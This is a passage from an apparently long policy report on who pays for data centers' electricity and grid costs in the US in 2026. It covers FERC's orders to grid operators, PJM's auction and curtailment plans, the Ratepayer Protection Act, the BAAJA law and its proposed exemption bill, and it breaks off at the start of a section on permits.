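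The boundary affects household bills. Suppose a data center needs new transmission lines that cost $100 million a year, and its utility accounts for a tenth of the region's demand. If federal rules spread the cost across the region, customers of other utilities pay $90 million, and their state regulators can't refuse the bill. If FERC assigns the whole cost to the data center's utility, customers elsewhere pay nothing, but the state regulator still has to decide whether the utility collects the $100 million from the data center or from everyone it serves. If the state spreads the cost among all the utility's customers, its households pay more than they would under regional sharing, because the utility owes $100 million instead of $10 million.

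FERC likewise says that it guards against cost shifts among transmission customers, most of which are utilities, and leaves it to the states to prevent cost shifts among retail customers.

### The Energy Secretary's request

On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to write rules for connecting large customers to the transmission system. He used Section 403 of the Department of Energy Organization Act, which lets the secretary propose a rule and set a deadline but leaves the decision to FERC. In 2018, FERC unanimously rejected an earlier secretary's proposal to support coal and nuclear plants.

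Wright wanted connections to be "timely, orderly, and non-discriminatory", according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center, Large Load Interconnections* (2026). The law firm White & Case explains that his department also asserted that FERC had jurisdiction over these connections. A rule on those terms would have moved much of the process from the states to the federal government.

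Grid operators wanted to know whether that claim was right. In its comments, New York's operator, NYISO (2025), asked FERC to clarify how far its jurisdiction over large customers' connections extends, citing FERC's recent rejection of a proposed tariff from Tri-State, a power supplier in the West. Without a clear answer, an operator could spend months on new rules and then learn that the states had jurisdiction, as later happened to PJM.

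Wright had asked for final action by April 30, 2026. Two weeks before that date, FERC announced that it would act by June, according to the *FERC Docket Tracker* (2026), a timeline by ACEG, a coalition that promotes transmission.

### Data centers beside power plants

In December 2025, FERC found that PJM's rules were unfair because they lacked clear terms for co-located data centers, which sit beside a power plant and take some or all of their electricity from it.

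PJM's old rules for behind-the-meter generation suited small customers, such as a house with solar panels. JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads* reports that FERC found the rules a poor fit for data centers, which might draw power from the grid when an adjacent plant broke down. A sudden 600-megawatt increase in demand might affect PJM's grid, while the loss of a few solar panels makes little difference.

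FERC told PJM to offer three kinds of transmission service to the utility or supplier that serves a co-located data center. FERC (2026) restated the requirement in a follow-up order in June.

| Service | What the data center gets from the grid | Effect on cost and speed |
|---|---|---|
| Network service, with an interim version | Its full demand, but with possible interruptions until the grid upgrades are complete | It can connect before the upgrades are ready |
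| Firm contract demand | A fixed amount that it reserves | It pays for capacity, and a smaller reservation may need fewer upgrades |
| Non-firm contract demand | Power only when the lines have room and there is no emergency | It pays no capacity charge, since PJM doesn't plan for its demand |

For example, a 600-megawatt data center beside a 500-megawatt gas plant might reserve 100 megawatts of firm service. If the plant failed, a protection system would stop the data center from drawing more than 100 megawatts from the grid. At the latest auction price of $325 per megawatt-day, capacity for 100 megawatts costs about $12 million a year, compared with $71 million for 600. The data center would also have to pay for the gas plant, so it might not save money overall.

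In *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*, the law firm Foley & Lardner expects these options to help some developers avoid expensive upgrades and long waits. Neighbors should also benefit if the data center stays within its limit, because PJM would buy less capacity for it.

FERC asserted only part of the jurisdiction Wright had claimed. Sidley's *FERC Charts a New Path for Large Load Co-Location in PJM* (2026) explains that FERC asserted authority over the power plant's connection and the transmission service, but declined to decide who has authority over the data center's connection. In June 2026, FERC largely upheld the ruling after several parties challenged it, according to the National Law Review.

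### Six orders instead of one rule

On June 18, 2026, FERC sent a separate order to each of the six grid operators it regulates instead of writing a national rule. The orders gave the operators 60 days to defend their existing rules for large customers or propose new ones. The six are PJM, NYISO, the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), ISO New England and the California Independent System Operator (CAISO).

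To speed up connections, FERC asked for quicker studies of transmission requests and a way to study power plants together with nearby large customers. To protect other customers, it asked for public information about the cost of transmission for large customers and for rules against cost shifts. It also asked for terms covering on-site power and for new services for data centers that can reduce their demand.

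FERC issued six separate orders because the regions differ, and the evidence supports that reasoning. California had a surplus of more than 2.5 gigawatts above its reliability standard and expected data centers to add 1.8 gigawatts by 2030, according to Climate Solutions Law (2026). PJM was short of capacity, while SPP already had a fast process for very large customers. A national rule written for PJM's shortage would have suited California poorly.

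Separate orders also let FERC avoid ruling on who controls a data center's physical connection, which is the hardest legal question. FERC has clear authority over transmission service, so it could require better terms for that service without such a ruling.

FERC's six show-cause orders changed no tariffs and prescribed no particular rules, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reported that FERC had stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted but put grid operators on a "short leash". The Energy Department still praised the decision. FERC Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to find their own, according to *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection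 decision* (Howland, 2026).

FERC can carry out that warning under section 206 of the Federal Power Act, which lets it replace an operator's rule after finding the rule "unjust and unreasonable". That takes time and evidence, so operators that file plausible rules will probably keep most of what they file.

The orders don't apply in much of the Southeast and the West, where there is no grid operator, although White & Case says FERC kept Wright's original request open for possible action in those areas. FERC also told operators to allow reasonable time to finish agreements that were almost complete. This is fair to companies that negotiated under the old rules, but some very large projects may never be subject to the new ones.

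### Keeping data centers connected during a disturbance

On July 16, 2026, FERC ordered reliability standards for computing loads, meaning data centers and similar customers. The order addresses sudden drops in electricity demand rather than high bills. Data centers protect their computers by switching to batteries and backup generators when grid voltage dips. One data center can do this harmlessly, but if dozens switch at once, the grid suddenly has far more power than it needs.

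In July 2024, a transmission line fault in northern Virginia caused data centers using about 1,500 megawatts to drop off the grid almost at once. Operators had to cut power plant output to keep the voltage from rising too far.

Federal authority over large customers is fairly strong on reliability. In 2005, Congress gave FERC power over the reliability of the whole high-voltage grid, including in Texas, and that power covers companies that use the grid as well as those that own it. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry body that FERC oversees, writes the reliability standards, and FERC approves them or sends them back. Approved standards are compulsory, and violators can face fines.

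In November, PJM proposed its own "ride-through" rules rather than wait for a national standard. The rules set how large a grid disturbance a data center must tolerate before it may switch to backup power. Such rules make data centers pay for sturdier equipment. They do little for household bills in an ordinary year, but they could help prevent a blackout, which would cost households a great deal.

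### The special auction for new power plants

In January 2026, the White House and the governors of all 13 PJM states asked PJM to hold an emergency auction for new power plants, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026). PJM's regular auction was attracting very few new plants. Gayed (2026) reports in *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage*, an investor newsletter, that the regular auction in July secured only 525 megawatts from new plants and upgrades to old ones.

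The regular auction pays for one year of capacity at a capped price, which is a weak basis for borrowing a billion dollars or more to build a plant. In the special auction, PJM would offer commitments of up to 15 years and pay an average of up to $555 per megawatt-day. PJM filed the plan on July 31 to cover a 6,831-megawatt shortfall for the year that begins in June 2028. At the maximum price, that capacity would cost about $1.4 billion a year.

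PJM acknowledged that the success of its backstop auction plan depended on states protecting their retail customers from cost shifts (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). It planned to start taking offers on September 30. On September 29, FERC accepted most of the plan, including the price limit, but suspended it for five months because of concerns about who would pay. PJM postponed the auction, and FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, criticized the "mess" (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*).

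PJM filed a new version of its reliability backstop proposal on October 29. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026) explains that utilities would report how much their large customers' demand will grow between summer 2026 and 2028/29. PJM would divide the cost among areas according to that growth, so an area with no growth from large customers would pay nothing. If an area accounted for 30% of the growth, electricity suppliers there would pay up to $415 million a year for the full 6,831 megawatts.

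This is much better for households than the regular auction, where everyone pays the higher price. But PJM can bill only the suppliers, so a state with large data centers would still need its own rules to make suppliers pass the cost to the data centers.

The auction may also be tiny. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated that it could buy as little as 630 megawatts because utilities had lowered their forecasts for large customers (reported in Howland (2026), *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). The earlier forecasts may have been inflated, but utilities also have a new reason to be cautious, because reporting higher growth now means a higher bill for their area. If they have become too cautious, PJM will buy too little and the shortage will continue.

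PJM plans to take offers from March 1 to March 28, 2027, and announce the results on May 10, less than 13 months before the shortage it wants to cover. A conventional plant that isn't already well under way can't open in that time, so batteries and upgrades to existing plants have the best chance of helping in the first year.

Gayed argues that private contracts work better than special auctions. On October 6, Google signed a 20-year agreement to buy 890 megawatts of additional output from Constellation's nuclear plants in Illinois, Pennsylvania and New Jersey. That is about 13% of the July shortfall, but the first upgrade isn't due until 2028 and the last until 2032. The auction and the contracts can also work together, because PJM will buy less if data centers contract for their own new supply first.

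### Why FERC rejected PJM's curtailment plan

PJM also needed a plan in case the new plants arrived too late. On August 13, it asked FERC to approve a rule under which new data centers of 50 megawatts or more would cut their electricity use before other customers in an emergency, unless they had brought enough new generation. PJM presented this as a way to connect data centers without making the power supply less reliable for everyone else. The rule would have started in June 2027.

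The plan would also have helped with bills. Starting with the auction for 2029/30, PJM would have stopped buying capacity for the data centers that had agreed to go first, according to Gayed. Their demand would then no longer have raised the capacity price for households across the region, which is the problem that state tariffs can't solve.

On October 9, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan. It said several provisions "appear to place obligations directly on eligible new large loads", which are mostly retail customers, and that PJM would dictate which retail customers lose power. Howland (2026) reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* that FERC also thought the plan might be discriminatory. A new data center would have lost power before an older one of the same size, even though both put the same strain on the grid.

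PJM had expected the legal objection. In a June draft, PJM (2026) argued that the plan relied on FERC's authority over transmission, and that PJM would supply information while the states decided how to reduce retail demand. FERC didn't accept that the final version stayed within federal authority.

The decision seems to conflict with the December order, in which FERC itself told PJM to create a service that cuts off data centers in emergencies. The difference is probably that the service is optional, since a co-located data center can choose it or pay more for a firm one. PJM's plan would have cut off new data centers first unless they found their own generation, which is harder than choosing a different service.

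FERC had already turned down another way to limit new data centers' effect on supply. Monitoring Analytics, PJM's market monitor, filed a complaint asking that PJM's rules state that reliable service requires enough generating capacity as well as enough transmission lines. FERC denied the complaint because the monitor hadn't met the legal standard, but acknowledged that it raised "very important issues", according to a summary circulated by New York's reliability council (NYSRC, 2026).

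Two small parts of PJM's plan survived. PJM can define a large customer as one that needs 50 megawatts or more, and it can keep a registry of these customers. The registry should at least make it harder for the same project to appear in several utilities' forecasts.

The ruling leaves curtailment largely to the states, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026). Texas already has a curtailment law, but it runs most of its own grid. In PJM, if Ohio required its data centers to cut back first and Virginia didn't, Ohio's cuts would free up power for Virginia's data centers.

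### What the grid operators proposed in November

FERC's June orders set an August 17 deadline, but operators could ask for up to 90 more days to develop proposals, according to NASUCA's *FERC ANOPR Interconnecting Large Load* (2026), a presentation for state consumer advocates. Most proposals therefore arrived on November 16. Patel (2026), in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*, counted five operators that had submitted reforms.

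PJM's proposal is the most ambitious on speed. PJM would study new power plants and large customers together and finish in one year, instead of the two it now projects. Under the plan, described in PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026), developers would get quick early results, then decide whether to put up money and prove that their projects are ready. PJM would study the remaining projects and show states which upgrades the data centers need, so that the states could bill the data centers for them.

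A joint study makes technical sense. If a 500-megawatt power plant and a 500-megawatt data center are proposed near each other, studying them separately might lead PJM to plan one set of lines to carry the plant's power away and another to bring power to the data center. Studying them together might show that neither set is needed.

Miller (2026), in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, argues that the change would slow connections for both power plants and customers. Miller works for the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, whose members want to connect quickly, so the objection is more than a defense of the old system. PJM's latest group of power plant requests already contains 715 projects totaling 201.5 gigawatts, according to POWER Magazine. Adding data centers would make the study larger, and each project that withdraws can change which upgrades the others need.

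Whether PJM meets its one-year target will depend on how many weak projects it can remove at the start. AEP Ohio's experience suggests that financial requirements can remove many of them. Developers still have to build the projects after the study, and PJM admits that study time is the part of the delay its planners can influence. FERC approved a separate fast track in June for up to 10 power plants a year, each of at least 250 megawatts and able to open within three years, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for ‘shovel-ready’ power projects*. If PJM filled every place for the program's two years and developers built all the plants, the program would add at least 5,000 megawatts.

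Howland (2026) reported in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* that other operators focused on flexible demand, rules for data centers that bring their own capacity, and clearer information about costs. Those choices reflect different starting points. SPP already studies large customers alongside nearby plants, so it needs PJM's overhaul less. California has spare capacity and mainly has to build what it has planned.

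Better cost information could help households more than faster connection studies. A state regulator can't charge a data center for a transmission upgrade if nobody has worked out which upgrades the data center caused. Faster connections could raise bills in PJM for a while, because a data center that opens a year earlier adds a year of demand to a market that is short of power.

None of this is final. PJM asked FERC to take comments for 60 days and decide within 120, which means around mid-March 2027.

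### Should FERC have more authority?

PJM's failed curtailment plan is a good argument for giving FERC more power. The plan addressed a regional shortage, but FERC couldn't approve it because it applied to retail customers. Without a federal rule, 13 states and Washington, D.C., would have to agree on a common rule.

A federal rule would also give developers the same requirements in every region. A company that wants to connect in five regions now has to learn five sets of rules, some of which may change while it is building.

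The main argument against wider authority is that it might speed up connections without protecting households. Wright largely asked for faster connections for large customers. If FERC controlled those connections while states still controlled retail rates, it could require a utility to connect a data center, and the state would have to answer for the higher bills. State regulators also know more about local utilities, and voters can more easily hold a governor responsible for electricity prices than a federal commission.

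If FERC claimed jurisdiction over all large connections without new legislation, states would almost certainly sue. Developers could spend years building under rules that a court might strike down.

A narrow expansion of FERC's authority would avoid most of these problems. Congress could let FERC decide when very large customers must cut their demand and how much they pay for regional capacity, while leaving household rates, zoning and the choice of power plants to the states. With that authority, FERC could have judged PJM's plan on whether it was fair and practical.

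Two Senate bills, S. 5199 and S. 4806, would settle the jurisdiction question. Any bill that this Congress doesn't pass before it ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats control.

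## What has Congress done about who pays?

In December 2026, Congress passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which deals mostly with permits but also makes large data centers pay more for the transmission grid so that other customers can pay less. Two months earlier, the Senate had blocked the Ratepayer Protection Act, a House bill that covered more kinds of cost but let any state reject its terms. On the day President Trump signed BAAJA, the Senate passed another bill that could exempt many data centers from the new charges.

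### A standard that states could reject

Representatives Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, introduced the Ratepayer Protection Act on June 18, 2026. It would have amended the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 (PURPA), which lists federal standards for electric utilities. State utility regulators must consider each standard, hold a public hearing and decide in writing whether to adopt it, but they are free to reject it. The same rules apply to utilities that no state regulator oversees, such as many city-owned ones.

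The method is indirect because the Constitution limits what Congress can demand of states. Congress can regulate electric utilities itself, as it does through FERC, but it can't order a state to adopt a regulation. In *FERC v. Mississippi* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld this part of PURPA 5–4, partly because states only have to consider the standards. Congress has since added standards several times, including one for electric vehicle charging in 2021.

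As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026) would have added a 22nd standard, for large customers. Regulators would have had one year to start considering it and two years to decide whether to adopt it. If the bill had become law in September 2026, a state could have waited until September 2028 to reject the standard.

The bill would have exempted any utility whose state had already adopted a comparable standard, held a proceeding to consider one, or voted on one in the legislature, even if lawmakers rejected it. It would therefore have mattered most in states that had not yet considered such a standard. ClearView Energy Partners, a research firm, expected the bill to "largely reinforce" a change that states had already begun, according to Howland (2026), in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*.

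### What the standard would have required

A state that adopted the standard would have had to make each large-load customer pay the "full, incremental cost" of any power plant, transmission line or local line the utility needed to build for it. The customer would have owed this even if it ended its contract or stopped buying power.

In the earlier example of a 600-megawatt data center, this rule would have protected the neighbors from paying for costly upgrades. If the upgrades were cheap, the neighbors might have lost the saving from average pricing, although the text did not prevent a state from charging the data center more than the minimum.

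The utility would also have had to obtain "financial assurances or contributions" to cover the cost of an upgrade before making it. Taken literally, this requirement is much stricter than what states have asked for. A new gas plant for the hypothetical data center could cost $1.8 billion, while the security that Texas regulators proposed in March would have been $30 million. A large technology company could guarantee $1.8 billion, but a small developer probably couldn't. Some regulators might have rejected the standard for that reason alone.

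The standard applied only to customers with a peak demand of 100 megawatts or more at one site or campus. That threshold is higher than those in Ohio, Indiana, Virginia and Texas, so more data centers could have stayed below it. Operating data centers would have kept their existing terms, at least until they asked for a new contract.

The bill didn't define which upgrades are "necessary" to serve a customer. Each state regulator would have had to decide whether distant transmission lines counted, and a data center with a lot of money at stake would have hired experts to argue that the utility needed the lines anyway.

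The standard also didn't cover increases in the market price of power, because a higher price in a capacity auction isn't an upgrade. Data centers could have kept raising bills in PJM even if all 13 states had adopted the standard.

### Why the data center industry turned against it

The original bill covered any nonresidential customer of 100 megawatts or more, including a steel mill. Before the House Energy and Commerce Committee voted in July, its leaders narrowed the bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9340* (2026) covered only customers of that size that needed electricity "primarily" for data storage and computing. This would have excluded factories but presumably not cryptocurrency mines.

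The Data Center Coalition, the industry's main trade group, had backed the original bill. Its president, Josh Levi, complained that the change singled out one industry and left the public exposed to the costs of other large customers. Kevin Dempsey, president of the American Iron and Steel Institute, welcomed the change and said it would let steelmakers keep investing in American manufacturing. Microsoft and Google had endorsed the earlier version and had not publicly changed their positions by July 22, according to *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act* (Davidson, 2026).

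Levi had the better argument in principle. If an aluminum smelter needs a new power line and closes five years later, its neighbors are left with the same kind of bill as if a data center had closed. But the change probably wouldn't have cost households much. Data centers account for most of the power that large customers have requested in Texas, and a state worried about smelters could have covered them in its own tariff.

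### From 417 votes to failure in the Senate

The committee approved the bill 52 to 0 on July 21. It also approved H.R. 6529 in the same package, which would direct FERC to hold a conference, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers' Growing Energy Demands*. The full House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act 417 to 3 on September 16, the date of CBS News' *House passes bill to shield Americans from data center energy costs* (2026).

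Supporters described the bill as stronger than it was. Brett Guthrie, the committee's Republican chairman, said it would "ensure that data centers pay their own way". But in the same press release, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce (2026) explained that state commissions would only have to "consider a strategy" for this. The bill required so little that it's not surprising almost everyone in the House voted for it.

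Castor argued for the bill in *Ratepayer Protection Act Remarks* (Castor, 2026), saying that electric bills had risen by more than 18% on average in a year and a half and that huge data centers could push them higher. Castor wanted to protect farmers and small businesses as well as families, a wider group than the "residential ratepayers" in the White House framework. Evans named similar groups.

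Some Democrats had wanted more from the start. Paul Tonko of New York, a senior member of the committee, said in June that it would be a mistake for Congress to stop there, according to E&E News' *Lawmakers, companies tread carefully on data center energy bill*. Tonko was leading a House version of a tougher Senate bill by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland.

Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, introduced the Senate version in July. He argued in *Husted leads bill to protect Americans from footing the bill* (Office of Sen. Jon Husted, 2026) that the country could build the energy infrastructure AI needs without passing the cost to working families and small businesses. Husted was running for election against Sherrod Brown, a Democrat who was attacking his support for data centers.

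In September, Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, blocked a Republican attempt to pass the House bill because it didn't go far enough, and proposed an alternative, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans* (2026). Republicans then forced a vote on September 30. The bill got 57 votes to 43, three short of the 60 it needed to advance. Only four Democrats supported it.

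Democrats dismissed the bill as little more than political messaging, according to National Journal's *Democrats block Ratepayer Protection Act, leaving data-center policy uncertain* (2026). Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, agreed that data centers should pay for the grid upgrades they need but said the bill "does nothing to establish this requirement" and called it a "Big Tech distraction". John Barrasso of Wyoming, the second-ranking Senate Republican, replied that protecting working families had overwhelming support in both parties and that Democrats had stood in the way. Boudreaux (2026) noted in *U.S. Senate tanks bill meant to shield Americans* that the vote deprived Republicans of an achievement to point to in the midterm elections.

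Durbin was right that the bill didn't require data centers to pay anything, but "nothing" is a bit strong. A reluctant regulator would still have had to hold a hearing, where consumer advocates could present evidence, and explain its decision publicly. Barrasso was right about the bill's support, since nearly every House Democrat had voted for it, but that didn't mean it would lower electricity bills. Supporters could have argued more convincingly that a weak law wouldn't stop Congress from passing a stronger one later, which it did within two months.

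### How the issue came back in BAAJA

On the day of the failed vote, four senators held a news conference on a deal they had negotiated to speed up federal permits. They were Democrats Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island and Heinrich, and Republicans Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia and Mike Lee of Utah. Lee, who chairs the Senate's energy committee, had said in June that data center energy bills were not a priority for the committee. By July, he was saying the subject had come up in the permitting talks.

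The September draft of the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (BAAJA, 2026) has a section called "Ratepayer protection" and another on collecting data about "computational load entities". Dozens of other sections cover environmental reviews, pipelines, dams and power lines.

Democrats won control of both chambers starting in January in the November midterm elections, which gave the negotiators a deadline. Many Democrats wanted to wait and write a bill that favored wind and solar power, but Republican leaders wanted to pass the current bill before Democrats took control.

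The Senate approved BAAJA 62 to 33 on November 19. Fifteen Democrats voted for it, and two Republicans, Josh Hawley and Mike Rounds, voted against it. Oregon's two Democratic senators, Jeff Merkley and Ron Wyden, had delayed the vote to seek amendments, including a ban on data centers on public lands. The bill passed without amendments from rank-and-file members, according to ABC News' *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026).

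The House passed BAAJA by 249 to 176 on December 1. Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to boost data centers*, counted 46 Democrats in favor. Most of the opposition concerned parts of the bill other than who pays. According to MPR News' *House passes bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026), Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said some of the changes to environmental review went "way too far", and other lawmakers said tribal nations feared losing their say over projects. How a member voted is therefore weak evidence of whether they wanted data centers to pay more.

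Trump signed the bill into law as H.R. 2347 on December 3, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026). It had started in the Senate as S. 5653.

### What BAAJA requires data centers to pay

The mandatory part of BAAJA concerns transmission. In *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA*, Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) at the consulting firm Grid Strategies explain that the bill, as introduced, requires utilities to charge data centers more for transmission service and use the extra money to reduce what other customers pay for it. They call this a major shift in how the country prices transmission.

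In a hypothetical example, a transmission system costs $1 billion a year and serves 10,000 megawatts of peak demand, so each megawatt costs $100,000 a year. A 600-megawatt data center then needs new lines that cost another $100 million a year.

| Method of charging for transmission | Data center pays per year | Everyone else pays per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before the data center arrives | Nothing | $1,000 million |
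| Everyone shares all the costs equally per megawatt | $62 million | $1,038 million |
| Data center pays only for its new lines | $100 million | $1,000 million |
| Data center pays for its new lines plus a share of the old ones | $157 million | $943 million |

If everyone shares the costs, the neighbors pay $38 million more than before. If the data center pays only for its new lines, the neighbors pay the same as before. They save money only if the data center also pays its share of the existing system, but Ari Peskoe warned that FERC's 1994 pricing policy might forbid that. Goggin and colleagues' description of BAAJA suggests that it overrides the policy. If so, it removes one of the main obstacles to technology companies keeping their promise to pay their full costs.

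States can't reject this part of the law the way they could have rejected the PURPA standard, because federal regulators already control most transmission rates. The rest is optional for states, including BAAJA's "Ratepayer Protection Floor", a set of additional policies they could adopt to protect customers. States could also use revenue from data centers to reduce existing customers' rates, according to a fact sheet from Heinrich that Edwards cites.

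That fact sheet describes the federal duty more broadly than Goggin and colleagues do: federal regulators must make large data centers cover their electricity costs as well as the grid upgrades they need. It's harder to see how FERC could make them cover electricity costs on its own, since it can't set retail rates. FERC can now cite an act of Congress when it charges data centers for transmission, but it will probably need the states' help to make them pay for power plants and local lines.

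Even for transmission, how much households pay may depend on their state. If FERC raised the charge for a utility with many data centers and the state spread the increase over all customers, households would pay part of a charge that Congress meant for data centers. A state with a separate class for large-load customers could avoid this by billing that class for the whole increase.

Utilities must also report their sales to data centers separately. This requirement has received little attention, but it could be quite useful because the figures for data centers' electricity use are so uncertain. Separate figures would help state regulators forecast demand and check whether data centers are paying their share.

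The law also creates a Data Center Community Assistance Program, which offers technical advice to local governments. The advice could help counties with small planning offices deal with developers' lawyers and engineers, but the program doesn't affect what anyone pays.

### How much could households save?

Goggin and colleagues estimate that utilities could collect $55 billion in transmission costs from data centers under the law, $35 billion more than under current policy. According to Heinrich's office, the figures cover a decade. The estimate comes from a white paper that the philanthropy Arnold Ventures supported.

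An extra $35 billion would save each household little if it were spread across the whole country. It comes to $3.5 billion a year, and customers other than data centers use about 3,900 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. If all of them benefited equally, they would save about 0.09 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $9 a year for a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours. The saving should be larger near big clusters of data centers and close to zero in places that have none.

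By comparison, the earlier estimate is that data centers added roughly $107 to such a household's capacity costs in PJM for 2026/27. Charging data centers more for transmission doesn't change the price in PJM's capacity auction. At the national average, the new charges would cover less than a tenth of the increase that household already faces.

J. Mijin Cha of the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Kevin Kircher of Purdue University argued in a memo to congressional staff that the bill would speed up data center construction against voters' wishes, with little or no benefit for affordability (*BAAJA Data Center Provisions Have Few Affordability Benefits*, 2026).

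A saving of $9 a year fits the description "little". Whether BAAJA raises bills overall depends on what companies build first. If it mostly helps data centers open sooner, demand will grow in markets that are already short of power, and the higher prices could easily cancel the saving. If it mostly helps power plants and transmission lines, bills could fall by more than $9 a year. The law's supporters expect the second outcome. *Trump signs permitting bill into law* (Portuondo, 2026) reports that Trump predicted the largest boom in infrastructure investment since the interstate highways. That is hard to take seriously as a forecast, but more supply would address the problem in PJM more directly than a transmission charge.

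### The exemption bill

On December 3, the day Trump signed BAAJA, the Senate passed a bill to amend it. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked for unanimous consent and nobody objected, so the bill passed without a recorded vote. The bill would exempt data centers that primarily provide internet or cable access, telecommunications or other communications services, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Johnson (2026), *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole*.

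An exemption for telephone and cable companies would probably matter little if it covered only buildings full of network switches, since few of them use as much power as an AI data center. But the environmental law group Earthjustice warned that the wording on "information services" might be broad enough to cover all cloud computing, as well as AI services such as ChatGPT and Claude, though it said the effect is uncertain.

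A lot would depend on how FERC interprets "primarily". A data center used only to train AI models doesn't provide a communications service, but the owner of one that answers users' questions over the internet could argue that it does. Many large data centers could do both and change the proportions from month to month. If FERC accepted the broad reading, much of the extra $35 billion would disappear, and developers would have a good reason to describe every new campus as a cloud facility.

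Johnson, who writes for the climate policy site Hill Heat and opposes the exemption, says negotiators originally planned to include these changes as a final technical amendment before the Senate voted on BAAJA. The bill also contains changes unrelated to data centers, including protections for landowners near new transmission lines, and a senator could have let it pass for the sake of those.

*House Oppose Exemptions to Data Center Ratepayer Protections* (2026), a draft letter to House leaders, gives the bill's number as S. 5854, while Johnson gives it as S. 5848 and links to a text under that number on Congress's website. Both describe an exemption that the Senate passed without a vote, so they almost certainly refer to the same bill. The link makes Johnson's number more likely to be right.

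The exemption wasn't law as of December 5. The House had scheduled it under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, with a vote likely on December 8. BAAJA got 249 of the 425 votes cast in the House, 35 short of two-thirds, so the exemption would need support from some members who voted against BAAJA. The advocacy group Food & Water Watch was urging people to call their representatives to oppose the exemption. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January.

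### How BAAJA compares with the White House's request

In its March framework, the White House asked Congress to ensure that households pay no more for electricity because of new data centers, but neither bill would have ensured this.

| | Framework's request | Ratepayer Protection Act | BAAJA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Recommendation with no legal force | Blocked in the Senate on September 30 | Law since December 3 |
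| Who is protected | Households | The utility's other customers | Other transmission customers |
| Who pays | Not specified, but it refers to the companies' pledge | New data center customers of 100 megawatts or more | Large data centers, unless the exemption bill passes |
| Which costs count | Any increase in household electricity costs | Upgrades to power plants, transmission and local lines | Transmission, plus other costs under policies that states may adopt |
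| Who enforces it | Nobody named | State regulators that choose to adopt the standard | FERC for transmission, states for the rest |

The Ratepayer Protection Act covered power plants, which are often the most expensive thing a utility builds for a data center, but it couldn't make any state act. BAAJA is compulsory where FERC has authority, but much of the cost falls outside that authority. Passing both would have protected households better than passing either one alone, because the PURPA standard would have pushed states to deal with the costs that FERC can't easily reach. Congress could still pass both, but the sponsors would have to start again in January unless the Senate takes up the House bill in the next few weeks.

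Neither approach limits market prices. To meet the framework's request in PJM, Congress would have to change how capacity markets treat data centers or require data centers to add enough new supply to offset their demand.

### Rival bills and a national moratorium

Several other bills would go further. Senators Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a guarantee that data centers won't raise consumers' utility prices. New data centers would have to use power sources separate from the grid, and existing ones would have ten years to switch, according to the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bill to Prevent Data Centers from Increasing Electricity Costs*. Representative Byron Donalds, a Florida Republican, introduced a similar requirement for energy and water. Tonko's bill would create separate queues for data centers that want to connect to the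 grid, according to the Office of Rep. Paul Tonko's *Section by Section Summary of the Power for the People Act* (2026). A milder proposal would let large customers volunteer to fund major transmission upgrades in return for service, according to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *The GRID Savings Act*.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want a national moratorium on data centers. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee and probably its next chairman, has expressed support, but in July the idea was still unpopular with many Democrats. Trump strongly opposes it and could veto it. A moratorium would be more reliable than any pricing rule at preventing new data centers from raising electricity bills. It would also stop them from sharing the cost of the grid in places with spare capacity, and it would do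 nothing about demand from data centers already running.

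## What permits does a data center's own power plant need?

A gas plant on private land mostly needs permits from state and local officials, and the most important is usually an air permit. A nuclear reactor needs a federal license, and any plant on federal land needs the consent of the agency that manages the land. Recent changes to federal permitting, including those in BAAJA, could therefore save time for a reactor but will save little for many gas plants.

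### What brings in a federal agency

Under the Federal Power Act, states make most decisions about where to build power plants, whether beside a data center or elsewhere on the grid. No single federal permit or process applies to every project, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025).

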